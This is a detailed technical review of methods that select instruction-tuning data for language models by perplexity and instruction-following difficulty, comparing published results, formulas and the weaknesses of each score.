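Each point in this correlation is a whole dataset, and the ten datasets differ in much more than perplexity. Examples in two of the three FLAN sets average 22 and 42 words, compared with 397 in UltraChat. Many FLAN answers are a few words long, which tends to raise perplexity. Training on such answers may also teach a model to reply without working through the problem, which would hurt it on mathematics and open-ended requests. The style of the answers could therefore explain both the high perplexity and the poor results. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since it correlated only modestly with the gains.

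A correlation between datasets also says nothing about which examples to keep within one of them. The trend inside every dataset can even run in the opposite direction, a pattern that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In this invented case, a developer splits three equally large datasets into thirds by perplexity and measures the benchmark gain from training on each third:

| Dataset | Low third: perplexity, gain | Middle third: perplexity, gain | High third: perplexity, gain | Whole dataset: perplexity, gain |
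|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | 2.0, 7 | 2.5, 8 | 3.0, 9 | 2.5, 8 |
| Worked solutions | 4.0, 4 | 4.5, 5 | 5.0, 6 | 4.5, 5 |
| One-word labels | 6.0, 1 | 6.5, 2 | 7.0, 3 | 6.5, 2 |

Gains shrink as perplexity rises down the last column, as Harada and colleagues found, but they grow with perplexity across every row. If a developer mixes the three datasets and keeps the lowest-perplexity third, the filter selects exactly the chat answers, and the gain is 8 points, compared with about 5 for a random third. If the developer has only the chat answers, the same rule gives a gain of 7 points, compared with 8 for a random third. (Real gains do not average this neatly.) Low-perplexity selection can therefore beat random selection in a mixed pool by finding the better source, but do worse than random selection within that source.

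### Tests within one pool

Finding out which part of a single pool is best requires training on each part separately. *InstructDiff* did this in four domains, with a pool of 10,000 examples for each, keeping the lowest, middle or highest 10% by perplexity (20% for programming). The target model was Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics and LLaMA3-8B for the other three domains. The table gives average benchmark scores.

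| Domain | Untrained base model | Low | Middle | High | Random | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.61 | 27.04 | 25.65 | 22.83 | 25.80 | 27.05 |
| General requests | 0.81 | 5.66 | 4.88 | 5.63 | 3.81 | 4.93 |
| Medicine | 47.87 | 49.81 | 42.43 | 50.50 | 46.76 | 53.14 |
| Programming | 39.6 | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 43.0 |

These results are the best direct evidence for low-perplexity selection, which beat random selection in three of the four domains. They are most convincing in mathematics, where a tenth of the pool did as well as the whole pool. The low part also beat random selection on four of the five mathematics benchmarks that make up the average, while the high part scored three points below random.

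The low part's advantage over random selection on general requests is weaker than it looks, because it comes entirely from one of the two chat benchmarks being averaged. The low part scored 9.20 on AlpacaEval against 5.44 for random selection, but 2.12 on Arena-Hard against 2.18. The high part did about as well as the low part on average, and keeping the longest responses averaged 6.98, better than any of the perplexity rules.

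On the medical scores, both ends of the ranking beat random selection, but the middle fell more than seven points below either end. If examples became steadily more or less useful as perplexity rose, the middle would lie between the ends. Training on a random tenth also left the model slightly worse than no training. Something other than perplexity probably affects these scores, perhaps the form of the answers. On programming, only the middle beat random selection, by half a point. The results tables give no error ranges, so a gap that small may be due to chance.

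*InstructDiff* also tests cutting both tails, but it uses a different score. It fine-tunes the base model on a random tenth of the pool, ranks examples by how much the loss on each one changes, and discards the 10% at each end. It then selects from the rest by the change in the model's uncertainty about the next token. Leaving out the tail cuts lowered the scores in all four domains, by 1.66 to 5.56 points. The complete method scored higher than all three perplexity rules in every domain. This supports the idea that extreme examples do harm, but the examples with extreme changes in loss are not the same as those with extreme perplexity, so it does not directly support a rule like *SynthCoder*'s.

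*PPL-Factory* tested the middle and high parts on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The target models were three Llama models that were already instruction-tuned. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training on 10% of the data.

| Problems | Target model | Middle | High | Random | *PPL-Factory* | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
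| GSM8K | 1 billion | 34.95 | 31.92 | 35.94 | 36.32 | 39.88 |
| GSM8K | 3 billion | 59.89 | 59.89 | 62.55 | 62.77 | 61.87 |
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 65.13 | 58.76 | 64.67 | 67.25 | 71.42 |
| MATH | 1 billion | 20.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| MATH | 3 billion | 24.2 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 32.0 | 27.2 |
| MATH | 8 billion | 33.2 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 36.2 |

The researchers also kept 20% and 30%, which makes 18 comparisons. The middle part beat random selection in five of them, and the high part did so in six. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) likewise found in *Rethinking Data Selection* that difficulty scores, including high perplexity, often fail to beat random selection.

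*PPL-Factory*'s method beat random selection in 17 of the 18 cases. It changes both the score and the selection rule. For mathematics, it measures the loss on the reasoning steps and the loss on the final answer separately, puts both on a common scale, and adds them with half weight for the answer. When keeping less than about 30% of the data, it draws at random from a middle band 1.5 to 2 times the size of the selection. The random draw is meant to keep the training set from filling up with similar examples.

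Most of the improvement seems to come from the new score. Selecting by the ordinary loss on the full response gave the smallest model 36.47%, 36.39% and 35.25% on GSM8K for the three shares, practically the same as random selection's 36.62%, 36.16% and 35.94%. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Two tables in the paper give different results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10% of GSM8K. *PPL-Factory*'s selection scores 67.25% in one and 70.24% in the other, and the figures for each of the simpler rules differ by about a point. The MATH test has 500 problems, so a lead of 0.4 points is a difference of two problems.

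The middle part has also had a test on a much larger pool. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* used the 2 million fine-tuning examples of Ling 2.0, a family of models from Ant Group, to train a 16-billion-parameter model. It compared 70,000 and 100,000 examples from the 30th to the 60th percentile with random selections of the same sizes. Each score is an average over four benchmarks and five runs:

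| Selection | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Middle perplexity | 81.87 | 82.49 |
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| Longest responses | 74.24 | 74.53 |

Training on all 2 million examples gave a score of 83.25. The middle part did slightly worse than random selection at 70,000 examples and about the same at the larger size. Most of the loss at the smaller size came from MMLU and BBH, the tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the middle part was 1.07 and 1.63 points behind. The study did not test the low or high part, so it is evidence against keeping the middle but not for keeping either end. Training on a random 3.5% of the pool came within 0.7 points of training on all of it, so a filter had little room to improve on random selection.

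### Task, budget and target model

The best part to keep depends most clearly on the task. *PPL-Factory* used the same three models for both sets of mathematics problems, but the high part beat random selection in five of nine comparisons on MATH and only one of nine on GSM8K. Yin and Rush kept the middle part for MMLU and the high part for BBH. They scored the data with task-tuned models, so their choice may not carry over to a base model's perplexity.

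The most useful perplexity range can differ between tasks, but the differences can be too small to guide selection. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) estimated how much pieces of pretraining code helped on several programming benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the estimated benefit rose steadily with perplexity. On DS-1000, which tests data-science code, it rose and then slowly fell, and on a Java benchmark it was highest at both ends of the perplexity range. But the estimates varied so little with perplexity that the study concluded perplexity was ineffective for finding the most helpful samples.

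The evidence on budget is thinner. *PPL-Factory* recommends the easiest examples to a developer who keeps 60–90% of the data, since the main benefit then comes from removing a noisy tail, and its randomised middle to one who keeps little. The paper derives the general form of such a rule from a trade-off between usefulness and coverage:

$$J(Q) = \int u(s)\,Q(s)\,ds - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P), \qquad Q^*(s) \propto P(s)\, e^{u(s)/\lambda}$$

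Here P is the distribution of losses in the pool, Q is the distribution in the selection, and u(s) is the usefulness of an example with loss s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the selection departs from the pool, and λ is the penalty for departing. The best selection, Q*, over-represents useful losses but still includes others. With λ equal to 1, an example whose usefulness is 0.7 higher than another's should appear about twice as often relative to its share of the pool. The rule approaches random selection as λ grows and a narrow band around the most useful loss as λ shrinks.

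The formula does not determine where that band lies, because u(s) could have any shape. *PPL-Factory* assumes that the shape depends on the budget. It supports switching to easy examples at small budgets with experiments on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where it measures success by perplexity. Whether the switch helps with instruction data is an open question. *When Less is More* summarises an older study on images by Sorscher and colleagues, in which the hardest examples were best when data was abundant and the easiest were best when it was scarce. That study concerned the total amount of data, whereas *PPL-Factory*'s rule concerns the share that a developer keeps, so for a large pool cut to a tenth, the study could favour hard examples and the rule easy ones.

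The *PPL-Factory* results do not support the idea that stronger target models need harder examples because they already know the easy ones. Averaged over the three shares of the data, high-perplexity selection on GSM8K scored 2.25 points below random selection for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.52 below for the 3-billion one and 6.19 below for the 8-billion one. On MATH, it raised the two smaller models' scores by about a point or less and lowered the largest model's by 1.6 points. This may be because a strong model finds most sound grade-school solutions predictable, so its highest losses fall on mistakes and odd formatting.

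Target models differ in family as well as size. *InstructDiff* ran its own selection method with models from different families and found that Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B agreed on only about 15% of the selected examples. Because the paper used Qwen for mathematics and Llama for everything else, the success of low-perplexity selection on mathematics could be due to the model as much as the subject. *PPL-Factory*'s mathematics comparisons vary the size of the target model but leave out low-perplexity selection.

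## Comparing perplexity with and without the instruction

A response can have high perplexity because of its wording alone. A poem scores high even when the request for it was clear, because any particular poem is improbable. A response made of stock phrases scores low even if it answers a different question.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the ratio of a response's average loss with its instruction to its average loss without it. Dividing the two is meant to cancel out the effect of the response's wording. For the instruction "Name the capital of Australia", the response "Canberra." had an average loss of 1.55. Without the instruction, "Canberra" might have a probability of 0.0001 and the full stop 0.05, which gives an average loss of 6.10. The ratio is 0.25, so the instruction removed three-quarters of the loss and is already easy for this model to follow.

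### The original procedure

Li and colleagues introduced the score in *From Quantity to Quality*. They first gave the base model, LLaMA-7B, a small amount of instruction training, because a model that only continues text may not treat an instruction as a request. To choose the training examples, they averaged the model's internal values over the tokens of each instruction in the pool to get one vector per instruction. They grouped the vectors into 100 clusters, took 10 examples from each, and trained the model on these 1,000 examples for a single pass.

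The briefly trained model then processed every pair in the pool twice. One pass gave L(y | x), the average loss of the response y given its instruction x, which is the logarithm of the response perplexity. The other gave the average loss of the response by itself:

$$ L(y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j \mid y_{<j})$$

N is again the number of tokens in the response. The IFD score is L(y | x) divided by L(y). Extra context usually makes text easier to predict, so the ratio is normally below 1. Li and colleagues discarded every pair with a ratio above 1, reasoning that the response probably did not belong to the instruction. They then trained the target model on the remaining pairs with the highest ratios, which made up between 5% and 15% of the pool in most experiments.

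The brief training improved the selections. About 300 examples gave the full benefit, and 1,000 random examples did nearly as well as the clustered ones. Even without the brief training, a model trained on the top 10% of Alpaca beat one trained on the whole pool. But when Li and colleagues scored the pool with a model already trained on all of Alpaca, training on the selections worked no better than training on the full pool. They left out the brief training in their later experiments with LLaMA2 models.

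### Dividing losses or dividing perplexities

In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues kept the name IFD but divided perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so dividing two perplexities amounts to subtracting two losses:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} = e^{L(y \mid x) - L(y)} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{p(y_j \mid y_{<j})}\right)$$

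Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response, so the sum on the right is the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y). That quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the instruction and the response, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x; y) = \log\frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} = e^{-\mathrm{PMI}(x; y)/N}$$

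A perplexity ratio of 0.5 therefore means that the instruction doubles the probability of a typical token in the response. A ratio of 1 means that the instruction gives this model no information about the response. This interpretation assumes that the probability the model assigns to a response with no preceding text reasonably approximates how common that response is overall.

The loss ratio uses the same information differently:

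$$\frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PMI}(x; y)}{N\,L(y)}$$

The loss ratio is the share of the original loss that remains, whereas the perplexity ratio depends on the absolute reduction in loss. If one instruction lowers the loss of its response from 2.0 to 1.2 and another lowers that of its own from 0.5 to 0.3, the loss ratio is 0.6 in both cases, but the perplexity ratios are 0.45 and 0.82. Both ratios equal 1 when the instruction leaves the loss unchanged, so a cut-off at 1 removes the same pairs with either ratio, but the two can rank the remaining pairs differently.

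The five examples that Li and colleagues chose to illustrate the original score show the difference. They presented the coronavirus description and the poem as worth keeping and the other three as not worth keeping. The last two columns are calculated from the losses they report.

| Response | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Loss ratio | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
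| Short description of the coronavirus | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Poem about an unseen force | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Summary of a talk about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| "Frustration", as the emotion in a tweet | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| First sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The Jane Austen quotation ranks last by loss ratio but second by perplexity ratio, ahead of the poem. (*From Quantity to Quality* gives the poem a score of 0.928, which does not match its losses. If 0.928 is right and one of the losses is wrong, the poem's perplexity ratio would be about 0.75 and the quotation would rank third.) The model already predicts the quotation well, so the instruction can remove little loss. Since a loss cannot fall below zero, the perplexity ratio cannot fall below 1/PPL(y), which is 0.61 for the quotation. Keeping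 the examples with the highest perplexity ratios therefore tends to select text that the model can already predict without the instruction.

Length affects both versions. An instruction that lowers the total loss of a response by 30 lowers the average by 3 if the response has 10 tokens, but by only 0.1 if it has 300, giving perplexity ratios of 0.05 and 0.90. High-IFD selection will therefore tend to favour long responses, while high-perplexity selection tends to favour short ones. Li and colleagues regard the low scores of very short answers like "Frustration" as a strength of the method.

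### Results on Alpaca and WizardLM

To compare two models, Li and colleagues had both answer the same test instructions and asked ChatGPT or GPT-4 to rate the answers from 1 to 10. The judge saw each pair of answers twice, in both orders. A model won if it scored higher in both orders, or higher in one and level in the other. The pairwise winning score sums this up:

$$\text{winning score} = 1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

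The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the models are level. GPT-4 rated the model trained on about 5% of Alpaca above the official Alpaca model. It also rated a model trained on about 10% of WizardLM, a pool of more complex machine-written instructions, above one trained on the full pool.

Three people then compared answers to 100 of the test instructions, and a majority vote decided each one. The 5% Alpaca model won 49, tied 25 and lost 26, a winning score of 1.23. The 10% WizardLM model won 37, tied 32 and lost 31. A lead of six in 100 could easily be chance, so the human result on WizardLM supports only the claim that a tenth of the data did about as well as all of it.

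These comparisons do not separate the effect of the score from the effect of using less data, so Li and colleagues also trained models on other 5% selections from Alpaca. The next table gives their scores on ARC (school science questions), MMLU, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and the average of these three and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). The last column gives the high-IFD model's wins, ties and losses against each of the others, as judged by humans.

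| Training data | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of four | High-IFD model's record against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 42.65 | 41.73 | 39.55 | 50.21 | 49 / 25 / 26 |
| Highest IFD, 5% | 53.92 | 36.51 | 38.33 | 52.06 | – |
| Random, 5% | 53.52 | 32.90 | 36.67 | 50.61 | 58 / 23 / 19 |
| Lowest IFD, 5% | 53.92 | 34.83 | 35.25 | 50.77 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| Highest response loss, 5% | 51.45 | 35.41 | 26.67 | 47.51 | 76 / 15 / 9 |

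High-IFD selection beat random selection on the benchmarks and with human readers, and the margin of 58 to 19 is too large to be due to chance. It also clearly beat selecting by the highest response loss, which is the same as selecting by high perplexity, so dividing by the loss without the instruction did improve the score.

The comparison with the full pool is less favourable. MMLU fell by 5.2 points and TruthfulQA by 1.2. The average rose only because ARC went up by 11.3 points, and random selection gained almost as much on ARC, so that gain cannot be attributed to IFD. On WizardLM, the average fell from 52.79 to 51.59 and MMLU from 37.75 to 33.08. The change in MMLU also depended on the base model, falling by 2.8 points when LLaMA2-7B was trained on the top 5% of Alpaca but rising by 1.6 with LLaMA2-13B.

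Human preferences and benchmark scores also differed for low-IFD data. The low-IFD model averaged slightly higher than the random one on the benchmarks, yet people preferred the high-IFD model to the low-IFD model by 87 to 5. This is probably due to the kinds of task at each end of the ranking, with story requests at the top and sentence rewrites at the bottom. ChatGPT rated 100 instructions from each end and scored the high-IFD ones higher on scope, complexity and depth, but lower on clarity and simplicity. A model trained on one-line edits will probably give short answers, which matters much less on a multiple-choice test than when someone is choosing between two replies.

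The gains did not extend to mathematics or code generation. On the mathematics questions in the WizardLM test set, the 5% Alpaca model won 21% of its comparisons with the full-pool model and lost 42%. On code generation, it won 28% and lost 39%. Li and colleagues suggest that base models with 7 billion parameters are weak in these areas and need more examples.

### Superfiltering and the raw perplexity baseline

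In an ablation for *Superfiltering*, which computes IFD with GPT-2, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on different selections from Alpaca, and GPT-4 compared each model with one trained on the full pool, using the 218 instructions of the WizardLM test set. These are the winning scores:

| Selection method | 5% of Alpaca | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw perplexity, from GPT-2 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
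| Random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| Cluster-based diversity | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| IFD, from GPT-2 | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| IFD, from LLaMA2-7B | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

A score of 0.261 means the raw-perplexity model lost about 161 more comparisons than it won. Random selection came close to the full pool, and selection by GPT-2 IFD scores beat the full pool at every size.

*Superfiltering* does not state, in its main text or appendices, which end of the raw perplexity ranking it kept. It may well have kept the highest perplexities, since the comparable baseline in *From Quantity to Quality* kept the highest losses. That would make the poor result unsurprising, because high-perplexity selection collects short answers and the judge's instructions included rating the level of detail. The ablation is good evidence that IFD improves on whichever end Li and colleagues kept, but people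 should not cite it as evidence against low- or middle-perplexity selection.

The advantage over the full pool shrank when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with better responses, generated by GPT-4. With LLaMA2-7B, the GPT-2 selections had winning scores of 1.014, 1.064 and 1.078 for the three sizes. The lowest score is a net lead of about three comparisons in 218. One likely reason for the smaller advantage is that many of Alpaca's original responses were poor, so a selection could gain by leaving them out. MMLU scores were 1.1 to 2.2 points lower than with the full pool at all three sizes, although the benchmark average was higher.

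Li and colleagues also combined the score with a check for coverage. They kept the top 20% by IFD, then picked a tenth of those so that each example left out was similar to one they picked. The resulting 2% of the pool, 1,040 examples, had winning scores of 1.028 on Alpaca and 1.078 on Alpaca-GPT4.

### What a high or low ratio can mean

A high ratio shows only that the instruction did little to make the response predictable. The instruction may be demanding. A difficult but correct proof might have a loss of 1.50 without its instruction and 1.41 with it. The response may also be so generic that it would suit almost any instruction. The loss for "Thank you for your question, I am happy to help" might fall from 0.50 to 0.47. Or the response may belong to a different instruction. If an account of the French Revolution is paired with a question about boiling eggs, its loss might fall from 2.00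 to 1.88. All three pairs have a loss ratio of 0.94, so high-IFD selection would keep them all.

The mismatched pair's ratio can stay below 1 because the instruction and its template still help the model predict the response. They indicate that the text is in English and that an explanatory answer will follow, which an empty context does not. The cut-off removes a mismatched pair only if the wrong instruction raises perplexity by more than these cues lower it. Mismatched pairs just below the cut-off rank highest, so the rule of keeping the highest ratios below 1 is especially likely to select them.

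*Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the chip-design language Verilog, uses the loss ratio more cautiously. It discards pairs with a ratio of 1 or more and treats the rest as the quality-filtered data, without favouring pairs near the cut-off. It describes 1 as a natural boundary with no parameter to tune. That is true of the formula, but the scoring model and the template still affect which side of 1 a pair falls on.

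Averaging over tokens is also a problem because, in a long response, the instruction may strongly affect a few informative words and leave hundreds of others unchanged. In two high-IFD examples, *T-SHIRT* (2025) marks the tokens whose predictability the instruction barely changes. One example gets a low score under the paper's own version of IFD, which counts only selected tokens.

Low ratios are ambiguous too. They are typical when the response repeats material from the input, as summaries and edits do. Suppose an instruction asks for a corrected version of a 300-token program, and the correction changes three tokens. The 297 copied tokens might have a loss of 0.02 each and the three new ones a loss of 5 each, for an average of 0.07. If the corrected program has an average loss of 1.0 without the instruction, the loss ratio is 0.07 and the pair ranks near the bottom, even if the bug was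 hard to find.

Later papers interpret the score in conflicting ways:

- *T-SHIRT* follows Li and colleagues and takes a high ratio to mean a harder and more informative example.
- *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which applies the score to preference data (pairs of better and worse answers), also removes the lowest ratios, as too easy.
- *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) takes a high IFD as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful. It also describes the ratio upside down, as perplexity without the instruction divided by perplexity with it, which would make a high value mean the opposite.
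- Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automatic Continual Learning*, use the same formula as *Superfiltering* but take a high ratio to mean that the instruction strongly influences the response, and a low one to mean that the response is generic.

The last interpretation contradicts the formula, because a generic response has nearly the same perplexity with and without its instruction, so its ratio is close to 1. Lin and colleagues kept ratios from 0.6 up to 1 to remove generic responses, but generic responses fall in that range. The mistake is not apparent from their results. On 429 medical test cases, a model trained on the 10,000 examples with the highest ratios made 302 correct diagnoses, and a model trained on all 30,000 made 301. The untuned model had already made 290, and they did not train a model on 10,000 random examples for comparison.

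### Difficult examples and helpful examples

Even if IFD measured difficulty perfectly, difficult examples might not be the ones that teach a model most. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, tested this using in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. They put a candidate example a into the prompt and measured how much it lowered the IFD of a related example b, with instruction x_b and response y_b:

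$$\mathrm{influence}(a \to b) = \mathrm{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \mathrm{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b)$$

If example b has an IFD of 0.80 by itself and 0.70 after the model has seen example a, then a's influence on b is 0.10. For each candidate, the method finds the 32 examples with the most similar instructions, divides them into five clusters, and takes the example in each cluster that a separate model rates most complex. The candidate's influence is its effect on those five examples.

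Difficult examples were not especially influential. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top 10% by IFD and the top 10% by influence shared 10.1% of their examples, about what two random selections would share. On WizardLM the overlap was 14.4%. The paper's abstract describes the relation between difficulty and influence as negative, but the rank correlations over the whole pools are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, correlations of that size would give overlaps of about 27% and 20%. The lower observed overlaps suggest that examples with the highest IFD scores are less useful than the rest of the ranking would suggest, perhaps because generic and mismatched pairs are concentrated among them.

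For their own selection method, Han and Huang gave more weight to influence on less similar examples and skipped candidates that closely resembled ones already chosen. They then trained Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 10% of each pool and compared the results with full-pool models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

| Pool | Target model | Highest IFD | Highest weighted influence |
|---|---|---|---|
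| Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama3.1-8B | 1.198 | 1.215 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral-7B | 1.248 | 1.261 |
| WizardLM | Llama3.1-8B | 1.186 | 1.169 |
| WizardLM | Mistral-7B | 1.294 | 1.308 |

Influence and IFD did about equally well, although influence takes 16 forward passes per example and IFD takes two. This weakens the criticism of IFD as a practical filter. It also raises the question of what the judge's scores measured, since selections with so little in common led to such similar scores. The comparison did not include a random selection.

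Longer answers may explain part of the gains. AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with a model as the judge, reports a plain win rate and one corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. On WizardLM, high-IFD selection raised Llama's plain win rate from 6.02 to 6.34 but lowered its corrected rate from 14.75 to 12.82. Mistral's plain rate rose from 4.60 to 5.84, while its corrected rate fell from 10.77 to 9.91. With Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, both rates rose, so length does not explain every gain. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. MMLU scores rose in all four settings, unlike in the first experiments with LLaMA-7B, but Llama's BBH score fell from 40.90 to 35.52 after training on the high-IFD part of Alpaca-GPT4.

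Training on the full pools gave better results than every selection method on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit requirements, such as those on format, keywords and length. On Alpaca-GPT4, high-IFD selection lowered Llama's score from 48.83 to 42.31 and Mistral's from 41.74 to 35.19. Han and Huang conclude that this ability depends more on the amount and coverage of data than on its quality. IFD's choice of tasks may have added to the loss. The filter discards the low end of the IFD ranking, where Li and colleagues found most of the exercises in following simple rules, such as replacing a word or rearranging a sentence.

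## Choosing between several answers to the same instruction

Perplexity can also rank several responses to one instruction. For example, a developer collects five answers to "Why is the sky blue?", scores each one under the target model, and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. This method keeps every instruction in the training set, whereas filtering the whole pool can drop entire kinds of task.

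Comparing answers to the same instruction partly separates quality from topic and difficulty. In a mixed pool, an answer about chemistry may have a higher perplexity than a greeting because of its subject or because the request was harder. Two answers to the same chemistry question share the same topic and difficulty, so a gap between their scores must come from something else. The answers can still differ in wording, length, detail, method and correctness, and perplexity does not separate these differences.

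### Responses in the model's own style

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) noticed in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* that models often learned more from answers by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 than from human-written solutions to the same problems. The machine-written answers also had lower perplexity under the target models, which they interpret as familiarity. To separate wording from content, they had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions into a lower-perplexity and a higher-perplexity set. They trained on 1,000 examples at a time. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after training on each set. ECQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

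| Answers from | Target model | GSM8K: lower, higher | MATH algebra: lower, higher | ECQA: lower, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mistral-7B | 60.0, 54.7 | 30.3, 23.1 | 72.2, 70.2 |
| GPT-4 | Llama2-13B | 42.4, 38.0 | 15.3, 13.1 | 65.5, 65.4 |
| Claude | Mistral-7B | 58.6, 49.4 | 27.7, 21.8 | 71.4, 70.0 |
| Claude | Llama2-13B | 43.3, 32.6 | 13.7, 12.1 | 67.8, 61.9 |

The lower-perplexity set did better in all 12 comparisons, but the test may not isolate the effect of familiarity. All six results for Claude's lower-perplexity answers are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for Claude's original answers. This suggests that the lower-perplexity set contained the originals and the higher-perplexity set contained the paraphrases. Paraphrasing can introduce mistakes and awkward phrasing, which could also explain why the higher-perplexity set did worse.

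In another experiment, Mistral-7B rewrote the human solutions in its own style, with two of its own correct answers as examples. It scored 51.0 on GSM8K after training on the rewrites, compared with 43.4 after training on the human solutions. On ECQA, the scores were 69.0 and 68.0. On algebra, only 24% of the rewrites reached the right answer. Training on the correct rewrites gave a score of 19.6, compared with 17.4 for the human solutions to the same problems.

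Lower perplexity did not always help. Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4 correct Mistral's answers with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.81 for answers that GPT-4 wrote from scratch. Mistral did better with the corrected answers on two of five tasks, worse on two and equally well on one.

### GRAPE

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces a selection method called GRAPE. It gathers responses to each instruction from existing datasets or several models, scores them with the base model that the developer will train, and keeps the most probable. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses as usual.

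The GRAPE paper describes its score as the conditional probability of the response, which leaves open whether to correct for length. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has 100 tokens at 0.8 each. The short answer ranks higher by total log-probability (−6.9 against −22.3), but the order reverses if we average per token (−0.69 against −0.22). *LARK* (2026), which uses GRAPE as a baseline, takes the average, which gives the same ranking as response perplexity.

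The first experiment used about 80,800 instructions in mathematics, programming and logic. Six models supplied extra answers, and Zhang and colleagues discarded those with wrong final answers. For all four target models, GRAPE gave a higher average score than the original dataset, answers from the strongest of the six models, or a random selection three times as large. With Llama3.1-8B, the average was 41.5 for GRAPE, 36.8 for the original dataset, 38.8 for the strongest model's answers and 31.7 for the random selection. None of these comparisons used a random selection of the same size from the same candidates.

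The second experiment had that baseline. It used 350,400 instructions from the training data of two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, with about 1.03 million responses in total. These are the averages over six scores, covering chat, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Responses used | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
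| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

For all three models, the most probable responses gave the best average and the least probable gave the worst, with random selection in between. (The paper's table labels the third row "Highest", but the text describes a lowest-probability baseline.) This ranking is the strongest evidence for the method. Most of the advantage over random selection came from chat, mathematics and programming. On MMLU, the test of knowledge, the advantage was between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

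The gain also seems to justify the compute. If scoring a pair takes a third as much compute as training on it, scoring 1.03 million pairs takes about as much as training on 343,000, which roughly doubles the compute for the GRAPE run. Training on all the responses still takes far more compute than this total, and it produced worse models. Generating new candidates would require additional compute.

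Zhang and colleagues found that the most familiar solutions made worse training data than the original dataset. Average scores fell by 4.3 to 7.4 points when they trained base models on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions.

### Long solutions from several models

Later tests have mostly used long worked solutions from several teachers, which are stronger models that write training data for a smaller one. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) first confirmed that the score worked for solutions from a single teacher. It split each teacher's solutions into thirds by probability, and training on the most probable third produced the best model for both teachers tested.

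They then mixed correct solutions from three teachers and chose one for each of 817 problems. For a 7-billion-parameter target model, the most probable solutions gave an average accuracy of 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for randomly chosen ones. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the accuracies were 63.2% and 65.1%, respectively.

Just and colleagues trace part of the problem to copying within a solution. In one example, a model calculates the answer 177 and then repeats it twice. The last digit has a probability of 16% the first time, 90.4% the second and 99.99% the third. This gives long, repetitive solutions an advantage over concise ones. Their alternative scores each reasoning step with only a few earlier steps as context, then averages the scores. It raised accuracy to 44.0% and 72.6%, but it needs a separate model pass for each step.

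Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in shorter answers. On ECQA, deliberately redundant answers had a perplexity of 4.94 under Mistral-7B, lower than the 5.55 for GPT-4's direct answers, although Mistral was unlikely to write in such a style. They propose measuring perplexity with an example of the target model's style in the prompt, taken from its answer to another question. This method selected better strategies for generating answers than plain perplexity did, but its average accuracy was only 0.66 points above that of the best single strategy.

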